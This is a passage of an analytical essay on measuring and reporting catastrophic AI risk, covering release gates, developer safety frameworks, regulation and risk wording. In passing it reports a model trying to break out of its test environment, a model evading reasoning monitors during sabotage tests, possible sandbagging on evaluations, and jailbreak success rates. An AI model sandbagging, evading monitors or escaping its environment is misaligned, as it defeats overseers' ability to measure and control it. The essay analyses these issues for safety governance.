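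Other inputs can depend on one another too. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be of little use to attackers, with 100 attempts at a 1% success rate, or very useful, with 1,000 attempts at a 10% success rate. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 100, or 50.5. Multiplying the average number of attempts (550) by the average success rate (5.5%) gives only about 30.

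Missing scenarios also make the total too low. The researchers chose their nine cyber scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before. They defend this choice for a twelve-month forecast, but it leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible. Adding scenarios together can make the total too high. Anterola and colleagues point out that stolen passwords are often the first stage of a ransomware attack, so a model that treats password theft and ransomware as separate may count some of the damage twice.

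The test can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. AISI's network has no defenders, which makes the success rate too high for most real targets. But AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Every estimate based on its scores would then be too low, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal the error. Murray and his co-authors expect that properly accounting for this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty in their models.

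### Nuclear reactors and the dispute over false precision

Critics of quantification worry that a number will seem more reliable than the guesses behind it. "$67.9 billion" has three significant figures, although one of its inputs has a tenfold range and others have no measured range. Someone who copies the figure into a briefing will probably leave out the pages of caveats. Wisakanto's bands are one answer to this problem, and Anterola's refusal to give a number for biological weapons is another.

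Murray and colleagues reply that experts must write down numbers to see exactly where they disagree. The pilot supports this. Without numbers, both groups might have agreed that a model which solves the hardest puzzles would help criminals "significantly", without discovering that one group meant an increase from 25% to 33% and the other an increase to 60%. A numerical prediction can also turn out to be wrong, as when a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears.

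Some evidence suggests that expert review catches bad numbers. While developing the method, the researchers sent a security expert twelve probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of incident data, so it is weak evidence that review would work for biological weapons.

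The nuclear industry had this dispute in the 1970s. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. An official review in 1978 concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

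The accident at Three Mile Island improved the study's reputation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. In the accident, a valve stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The study's ranking of the dangers had been useful, even though its critics were right about the uncertainty in its estimate of total risk. Risk models of this kind later became a routine part of nuclear regulation.

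The total is still hard to check. American reactors of the type Rasmussen studied have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years, with one core melt. At his rate, the chance of at least one melt by now would be about 20%, so this record doesn't rule out his estimate. But with only one melt, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 180,000 per reactor-year. A calculation can also go badly wrong if it treats backup systems as independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled the emergency generators of three reactors, and all three cores melted.

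The nuclear record supports using an AI risk model to compare steps and safeguards well before anyone trusts its estimate of total risk. If halving criminals' access to a model halves the expected damage under every expert's estimates, that result is useful even when the experts disagree tenfold about the damage. The comparison with reactors has limits, however. Reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, but Wisakanto and colleagues note that a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates and may fail in ways its designers never considered. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so engineers can keep correcting their estimates for it, but less than a year and a half after SaferAI's pilot, Cybench could no longer separate the best models.

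## Using a score to decide on a release

Risk models can leave the probability of a catastrophe uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but a developer with a finished AI model still has to decide whether to release it. The large developers mostly use gates, which are rules that tie a release or a safeguard to whether a score passes a set value. Using a gate takes less information than estimating a probability, so a score that only ranks models can be enough.

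### The decision rule behind a gate

Suppose a release is worth $B$, the harm would cost $L$ in the same unit, and the probability of harm is $p$. On average the release is worth $B - pL$, which is positive when

$$p < \frac{B}{L}$$

If $B = 2$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the developer should release the model only if the probability of harm is below 0.2%.

Now suppose the developer has no probabilities, only a rating of low, moderate, high or critical, and holds back every model rated critical. Two analysts agree with this cut-off but disagree about the probabilities (all invented):

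| Level | First analyst | Second analyst | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001% | 0.05% | release |
| Moderate | 0.01% | 0.1% | release |
| High | 0.15% | 0.19% | release |
| Critical | 0.3% | 30% | hold back |

Both analysts would make the same four decisions, although they disagree by a factor of 100 about critical models. The gate works if the probability of harm rises with the level and passes 0.2% between high and critical. Recoding the levels as 1, 2, 10 and 100 doesn't affect either condition. But someone still has to judge which levels are above 0.2%, because the ranking doesn't show that. If models rated high had a 0.5% probability of harm, the ratings would be the same, but each release would lose 3 on average.

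The rule also assumes that $B$ and $L$ are the same for every model. A more capable model is usually worth more, so it may justify more risk. If a release is worth 10 instead of 2, the limit rises to 1%, and a model with a 0.5% probability of harm passes. A fixed cut-off would wrongly hold that model back. But the developer usually estimates the benefit, and has an interest in making it high.

Delaying a release can be better than releasing now, even when the probability of harm is already below the limit. Suppose a model below the limit has a 0.1% probability of harm. Releasing it today is worth $2 - 1 = 1$, the benefit minus the expected harm. If a month's work on safeguards would halve the probability and the delay would reduce the benefit by 0.1, releasing it next month is worth $1.9 - 0.5 = 1.4$, so the developer should wait.

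The risk also accumulates over many releases. If a company makes 20 releases at the 0.2% limit and they cause harm independently, the chance of at least one harm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{20} \approx 3.9\%$$

The rule allows this because the 20 releases are worth 40 and their expected harm is also 40. People who would not accept a 3.9% chance of the harm need a limit on the total risk. Keeping the total to 1% over 20 releases would require a limit of about 0.05% for each, a quarter of the original limit.

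### The probability that a gate implies

Koessler and colleagues write that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they make decisions like these. A release gate implies a tolerated probability of harm only when combined with someone's estimates of the probability at each rating, and even then it may imply only a wide range. If a developer releases models rated high and holds back those rated critical, it acts as if $B/L$ lay between the probabilities for the two ratings. That range is 0.15% to 0.3% by the first analyst's estimates and 0.19% to 30% by the second's.

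The people who wrote the gate may have had no figure in mind. They may have chosen an ability that worried them, or one that they knew how to test. Models that pass the gate still carry some probability of harm, whether or not anyone has estimated it, so the inference holds as a statement about consequences, but not about what the gate's writers believed. Suppose a developer releases a model that an outside expert gives a 0.5% chance of causing harm. The developer may tolerate 0.5%, but it may also think the true figure is 0.05%, or value the release more than the expert does.

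Some authors may not have been weighing benefits against harms. Koessler and colleagues list other ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable, such as reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable, using the best available technology, or getting the consent of the people affected. A developer that installs the best available safeguards and then releases the model accepts whatever risk is left. That risk will vary between releases, so no single probability of harm describes the policy.

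Working out the probability of harm that a release threshold implies is still a good way to find inconsistencies. Suppose an expert estimates that a company's biology threshold allows the release of models with a 0.1% chance of contributing to a thousand deaths, while its cyber attack threshold allows a 2% chance. The company should explain the twentyfold difference or change one of the thresholds, even if nobody there ever considered either probability.

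The calculation also shows why it matters who sets the limit. If the company keeps the whole benefit of 2 but would bear only 50 of the 1,000 in losses, its limit is 4%, or 20 times the limit for society as a whole. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets gates for three kinds of capability. It is concerned with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

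| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
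| AI self-improvement | is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | fully automates AI research |

OpenAI says that High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and that Critical ones present a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. It also associates the High level in biology with a significantly increased likelihood of terrorist attacks. But OpenAI doesn't attach a number to "significantly" or "meaningful". An increase in risk from 0.01% to 0.03% a year and one from 1% to 3% would both be significant by some standards.

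A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers it to the public. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. The release decision is a matter of judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the test results and other evidence, decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the policy isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

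OpenAI may also relax a requirement if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It promises to relax it only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer. So OpenAI's response to a given level can depend partly on what competitors have released.

#### GPT-6 Astra

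OpenAI first applied its Critical level to a real model in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

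Acting on "cannot rule out" can be sensible even when the model probably hasn't reached the level. Suppose that under the existing safeguards a High model has a 0.05% probability of causing severe harm and a Critical one has 2% (both figures invented). If $q$ is the chance that this model is Critical, the overall probability of harm is

$$2\% \times q + 0.05\% \times (1 - q)$$

This exceeds the 0.2% limit once $q$ passes about 8%. A developer that waited until the model was more likely than not to be Critical would accept a probability of harm of about 1%, five times the limit.

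On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged in the same announcement that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, with limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

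OpenAI therefore released Astra even though it had rated the model's capability at the highest level on the scale. The rating led to delays, tests and safeguards, and the decision then depended on how much risk OpenAI thought was left. Press coverage blurred the difference between capability and risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had rated the model's capability as Critical, but judged the risk after safeguards to be low enough for release.

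It is hard to say how low the risk of severe harm is. The percentages in the announcement are test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. These results are good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse and better behaved than the older model, at least in tests. They don't give the probability of severe harm, because that also depends on what attackers do outside the tests.

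The standard that Astra had to meet is also unclear. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document two weeks before the designation. The September announcement describes the safeguards in some detail but doesn't compare them with a standard that OpenAI had set in advance. This weakens the gate more than the lack of a probability does, because a developer can run a sound gate without probabilities but should decide what counts as passing before it sees the result.

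OpenAI has since moved towards requiring a fuller argument. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, called for structured safety documents before certain frontier training runs continue. OpenAI would like these to become safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before each new stage of development, and OpenAI was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Passing each stage still depends on a judgement that the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

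### Gates at other developers

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also describe what a model can help people do. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI later used the same reasoning for Astra. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. To check this claim about what the safeguards achieve, a reader would need to know how much risk Anthropic considers acceptable.

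Google DeepMind comes closest to stating its thresholds as probabilities. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, several thresholds refer to help from a model that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model that reaches one of these thresholds needs safeguards, and Google DeepMind reviews the argument that they are adequate before releasing the model publicly. A threshold for expected harm could be a true risk threshold, but the framework doesn't give a number for the probability or the severity, and "severe scale" leaves open which of them has to be large. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of a thousand deaths both amount to 100 expected deaths, but a reader can't tell whether both would count.

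Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could lead to them. Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios, and rates the model critical, high, or moderate or lower. Two executives assign this rating before the model has any safeguards. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs. Meta then assesses the residual risk, usually by working through the scenarios again with the safeguards in place. Meta calls the levels "risk thresholds", but it defines them by how much the model helps an attacker and doesn't include how often anyone would attempt the attack.

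xAI does use numbers. In the risk management framework that it published in August 2025, it set a limit of 1 in 20 on how often a model may answer restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. It also required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone puts pressure on it. These limits are easy to check, and a model that exceeds them fails xAI's criteria for release. They are still limits on test results. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions, the harm depends on who asks them and on which 5% it answers. A model that answers one question in 20, but always the most dangerous one, is worse than a model that answers two harmless ones.

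#### Thresholds based on perplexity

OpenAI has also proposed a rule that all developers could share, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

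Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to words, not from probabilities of harm. At best, it can rank models by danger, which would be enough for a release threshold if lower perplexity reliably meant more danger. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step.

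The first problem can arise from something as simple as how a developer divides up the text. Suppose one laboratory splits a text into 200 pieces and its model has a perplexity of 8. If another laboratory splits the same text into 250 pieces and its model predicts the whole text equally well, that model's perplexity is

$$8^{200/250} \approx 5.3$$

A shared release threshold of 6 would block the second model but not the first, although the two are equally good. Laboratories could fix this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would also have to agree on a test text and make sure that no model had seen it in training. Outsiders would also need access to check the results. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

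The second problem is more serious for safety. The condition that danger rises with the score may not hold, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to carry out an attack if one reasons better.

### Comparisons and sums that the levels don't support

A level can be good enough for deciding on a release and still be useless for other purposes. People often make the mistake of comparing levels across domains. At OpenAI, a model can reach the High level by helping a novice create a biological weapon or by being as useful to OpenAI's researchers as a good engineer. The shared level doesn't mean these capabilities are equally dangerous. OpenAI requires tighter security for both, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for the biological one.

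Comparing companies by their levels is no safer. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biology against the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's tools as its baseline could give the same model a lower rating, because the model would add less to what people can already do. Even one company's test scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report released with the model, warns that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier reports, because the tests, policies and grading methods change.

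*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, converts the four levels of OpenAI's previous framework into a scale from 0.0 for no danger to 4.0 for critical capability. The scale is useful for saying that a model seems close to the next level. But the levels are still only ordinal, so nobody should average the values or subtract one from another.

The commentary uses the scale to defend the two lowest levels, Low and Medium, which OpenAI had dropped because they played no part in its decisions. Removing them doesn't change those decisions, but outsiders can no longer see when a model is approaching a level that does affect them.

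#### Subtracting points for safeguards

Subtracting points from a model's danger score to account for safeguards can understate the probability of harm. Suppose a model rated 9 out of 10 has 3 points subtracted for a good filter and is then treated like an unprotected model rated 6. If the probability of harm is 5% for an unprotected 9 and 0.1% for an unprotected 6, and the filter stops nine attacks in ten, the protected model has a probability of harm of about 0.5%, five times that of the unprotected 6. The subtraction would be right if the unprotected 9 had a probability of 1% instead, but that probability can't be determined from the score.

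The value of a safeguard also depends on the model it is used on. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning, according to the system card, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI's testers asked it to carry out sabotage. If a developer always subtracted the same number of points for monitoring, it would overstate the benefit most for the models that are best at evading the monitors.

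Attackers can also reduce the value of a safeguard by trying repeatedly. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the test requests succeeded, against 41% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold. But if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be over 99%. Astra still has an advantage, but it is much smaller than fivefold. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that fails once may always fail, and one that works once may always work. For this reason, the system card also includes a stricter test, which the model passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts.

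#### Treating "below the threshold" as safe

A model that scores below a threshold may still be dangerous. OpenAI regards any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. A result just under the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay below it. Zero failures in a test doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If Astra had faced 100 independent tests and never tried to break into the surrounding systems, its true rate of attempts under the same conditions could still be up to about 3%, by the rule of three. OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card six days after the release.

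Small risks from models below the threshold also add up. If a company releases 50 minor models, each with a 0.05% probability of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 2.5%. That could be more than the risk from a single model that is above the threshold but has strong safeguards.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Given these difficulties, why don't developers set their gates in terms of risk directly? A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, like the limits for aircraft and nuclear plants. Koessler and colleagues think it would be a better basis for decisions in principle, partly because it would let a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers and wouldn't lock it into particular safeguards too early. It would also limit motivated reasoning. A company that has written down a limit of 0.2% in advance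 can't easily decide that 1% is acceptable once a valuable model is ready.

The main objection to a numerical risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Koessler and colleagues also concede that such a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A developer with a limit of 0.2% and an estimate of 0.3% may find it easier to change an assumption than to improve a safeguard. Developers can also get around capability thresholds by testing a model half-heartedly, but outsiders with access to the model can repeat a capability test. They have no comparable way to check an estimate of a catastrophe's probability. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, bases its guidance on assessing capabilities.

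Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. Companies would define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. Suppose the limit is an added 0.2% a year and a risk model gives these invented estimates:

| Success rate on a test | Added probability of harm per year | If the estimates are ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
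| 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 4% |

The company might set its capability threshold at 30%, which leaves some margin. The table also shows that a model with a 50% success rate would need safeguards that prevent at least half of the harm. But if the estimates are ten times too low, the threshold should be 10%, and the same model would need safeguards that prevent at least 95%.

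The compromise leaves the uncertainty in place, because an error in the risk estimate becomes an error in the position of the capability threshold. But the company makes its estimates earlier, before it has a particular model to sell, and outsiders have time to criticise them. This advantage explains why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, even though they don't trust the thresholds enough to let them determine decisions.

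Most developers have not stated how much risk they will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that this and other basic inputs to risk management were underdeveloped across the industry, and that developers keep discretion over the most important decisions. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Such changes are hard to criticise without a stated tolerance. If a developer raises a capability threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned that the capability is less dangerous than it thought or has decided to accept more danger.

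### The EU code of practice and California's SB 53

Governments have mostly left the choice of threshold to developers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

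The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define criteria for accepting each large-scale risk they identify. Developers normally use measurable tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the definitions is optional. Developers must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They choose what probability of harm to tolerate and need not express it as a number.

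California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer considers the results when deciding whether to release a model. The law doesn't set a threshold above which a developer must withhold a model.

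SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so two developers could agree that an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening and disagree about whether the law covers it. SB 53's severity threshold is also far lower than the one in OpenAI's framework. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times the size SB 53 requires but would fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A model could therefore be below OpenAI's High level and still pose a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

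## Reporting a score so that it is not mistaken for a probability

A developer that uses a score to decide on a release usually publishes the score too, often as a single word or number. People outside the company then have to interpret it. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and avalanche forecasters have had the same problem for decades, and research on their readers shows where misunderstandings arise.

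### "Serious possibility" and Kent's table of odds

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording without noticing that they meant different odds by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

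Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

They had first tried eleven phrases, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for either the evidence or the reader. They reserved "possible" for events whose likelihood nobody could estimate, and did not want analysts ever to strengthen it with words like "serious".

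The table isn't much help with catastrophes because it has no phrase for a probability between 0 and 2%, where many estimates of catastrophic harm from AI fall. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for a deadly epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, are both in that gap, although one is five times the other.

Different professions also use the same words for different odds. Kent complained that the people who interpreted aerial photographs wrote "possible" where he would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its synonyms but much disagreement about other expressions. Official definitions still differ. US intelligence agencies now define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, while the UN's climate panel uses it for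 anything up to 10%.

### Numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table that translates the phrases it uses for likelihood into probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases as the IPCC intends. Participants read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability its writers meant.

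Some participants had no guidance, some could consult the table whenever they liked, and others saw the numbers next to the words in the sentence. Readers' interpretations matched the panel's definitions most closely when the numbers were in the sentence. Their estimates were less biased towards the middle of the scale, and they gave narrower ranges. Later experiments confirmed the advantage, including one with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages.

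Kent's supporters wanted to print his table inside the back cover of every intelligence estimate. The climate experiments suggest that this would have helped readers less than putting a few numbers in the text. Defining "low" in an appendix is likely to have the same weakness, especially since journalists will quote a developer's rating without the definition.

Budescu and colleagues later reanalysed the 2009 data and found that negative wording made people's interpretations worse. This is a problem for anyone writing about catastrophes, which are naturally described as "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

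### Five levels of avalanche danger

Avalanche forecasters in North America rate the danger as low, moderate, considerable, high or extreme, numbered from 1 to 5. The danger grows faster towards the top of the scale. One Swiss rule of thumb is that it doubles at each level, which would make level 5 sixteen times as dangerous as level 1, though a reader might assume five times from the numbers.

In *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023) examined how skiers, snowmobilers and other visitors to the mountains understand the scale's levels. They analysed 3,195 responses to an online survey in Canada and the United States. Participants used sliders to rate how severe they thought each level was, from 0 for no hazard to 100 for widespread large avalanches. The researchers fitted curves to the ratings of the 2,684 people who gave usable answers and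 sorted the curves into seven groups.

| Perceived shape of the scale | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Rises evenly | 61.3% |
| Flattens towards the top | 31.5% |
| Steepens towards the top | 7.2% |

The abstract gives 65% for the first row, but the two groups that the researchers label linear add up to 61.3%. On either figure, only about one person in fourteen thought the steps between levels got larger, as the forecasters intend. The sliders may have encouraged even spacing, since people who aren't sure might spread five levels evenly between 0 and 100, but that doesn't explain why nearly a third thought the steps got smaller.

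Training made little difference. About 57% of people with professional avalanche training saw the scale as rising evenly, compared with about 62% of the others. Among people without professional training, those who spent more than 50 days a year in the mountains were more likely than those who spent less time there to belong to the largest group that saw the scale flatten.

Most of them were still cautious at the top of the scale. About 91% said that an "extreme" rating would be enough by itself to keep them at home, and 62% stayed at home at both "high" and "extreme". So people can misunderstand how far apart the levels are and still use one sensibly as a cut-off. The misunderstanding is more dangerous when someone compares levels, for example by treating "considerable" as only slightly worse than "moderate".

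Newcomers can misunderstand even the order of the words on a risk scale. Morgan and colleagues asked 35 people who didn't normally read avalanche bulletins to put the five danger words in order, and 26 succeeded. Seven of the nine mistakes involved "considerable", which five people placed above "high". A developer whose scale includes both "high" and "critical" should therefore show the whole scale whenever it reports a level.

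### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk that its AI models will contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions their developers don't intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave almost the same rating for sabotage by its models. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said that Anthropic's overall assessment "remains that risk is low". In August, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

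The June and August statements are hard to reconcile if "low" is a level above "very low", because a rating can't remain low in June and then rise to low in August. But Anthropic seems to use "low" both as a specific level and as a general word that includes "very low". The February report's summary rates three of four dangers "very low", with or without a qualification, and then concludes that the risks are "low" for all four. Someone who read only the June card couldn't tell which sense of "low" applied.

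#### The event and the period

The February report describes the event as sabotage, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A footnote adds that Anthropic means an increase of, for example, 50% or more in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe". This is a relative increase, and the footnote doesn't give the baseline, so readers can't work out the absolute increase.

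The summary that assigns the ratings gives no probability range or time period for "very low". Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months, but readers can't infer the period from that schedule, because sabotage this spring might lead to a catastrophe years later.

Anthropic also uses "very low" to rate both the risk that its own systems add to the risk from other developers and the industry-wide risk if every developer had similar models and practices. With many similar developers, the second risk would be much larger than the first.

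The event being rated also changed between reports. The February definition included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. The April threat model excluded "honest mistakes", which narrowed the event, and replaced "catastrophic" outcomes with "harmful" ones, which seems to broaden it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, but the February and April ratings are for different events and aren't directly comparable.

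#### Why the rating rose

Anthropic attributed the August change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That can be a good reason, as it was for OpenAI's precautions with Astra, because even a small chance of a much higher risk raises the overall estimate. But the word "low" alone doesn't show whether a model became more dangerous or the assessors became less sure, and these call for different responses. If the assessors became less sure, better monitoring evidence could lower the rating without any change to the model.

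Anthropic's August report broke the expected harm from misalignment into factors and rated them in words such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat low". This makes the argument easier to follow and lets critics object to one factor at a time. But readers can't multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" to check the overall rating.

#### What outside reviewers examined

Outside reviewers have looked mainly at the evidence behind the ratings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a different rating in the February report, the "very low" risk from models that automate research. METR found that this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about whether the model could easily do an entry-level researcher's job, because Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The survey is useful evidence about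 capability, but it takes several more steps to conclude that the risk of catastrophe is very low.

METR (2026) also reviewed the sabotage rating for Claude Opus 4.6, using its own measurements and nonpublic material from Anthropic. Such access helps a reviewer judge whether the safeguards and tests support an optimistic rating, but it can't show whether the reviewer and the company mean the same thing by "very low". One might mean 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000, and they could still agree on the text, as Kent's board did.

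The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report's definition of misalignment, though with "important nitpicks". The praise seems deserved, since any estimate of misalignment risk needs a clear definition of misalignment. Anthropic has also published far more of its reasoning than a single number would convey. The February report covers eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and rates the main obstacles to each as weak, moderate or strong. For example, Anthropic admits there that monitoring is only a weak defence against a model that deliberately does poor safety research. But readers still have no way to tell how much risk Anthropic thinks is left.

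### A reporting procedure

Developers can avoid most of these misunderstandings with a few additions to the published score.

1. **Name the type of scale.** For most danger ratings, this means writing "ordinal" and explaining that the steps may be unequal. If the developer knows that the steps grow towards the top, as avalanche forecasters do, it should say so next to the rating. The report should also list all the levels in order.
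2. **State what the score orders.** It could be models, hazards or whole releases, before or after safeguards. If the definition has changed since the last report, the developer should rate the older models again or warn readers not to compare the two.
3. **Give the cut-off and the reason for it.** Readers need to know what the developer does at each level and why the line is there. "We chose this level because an outside panel judged that it calls for stricter security" is a reason, and so is "we can only review twenty hazards a month". The second shows that the cut-off has little to do with how dangerous the hazards are.
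4. **Say whether anyone has converted the score to a probability, and how.** The evidence might be a record of past outcomes, a risk model or the judgement of named experts. If nobody has made a conversion, the report should say that no probability estimate exists.
5. **If there is an estimate, give it as a range with its conditions.** The range belongs in the same sentence as the word, as the climate experiments suggest. The event, period, baseline, safeguards and form of release should be close by, along with who made the estimate.

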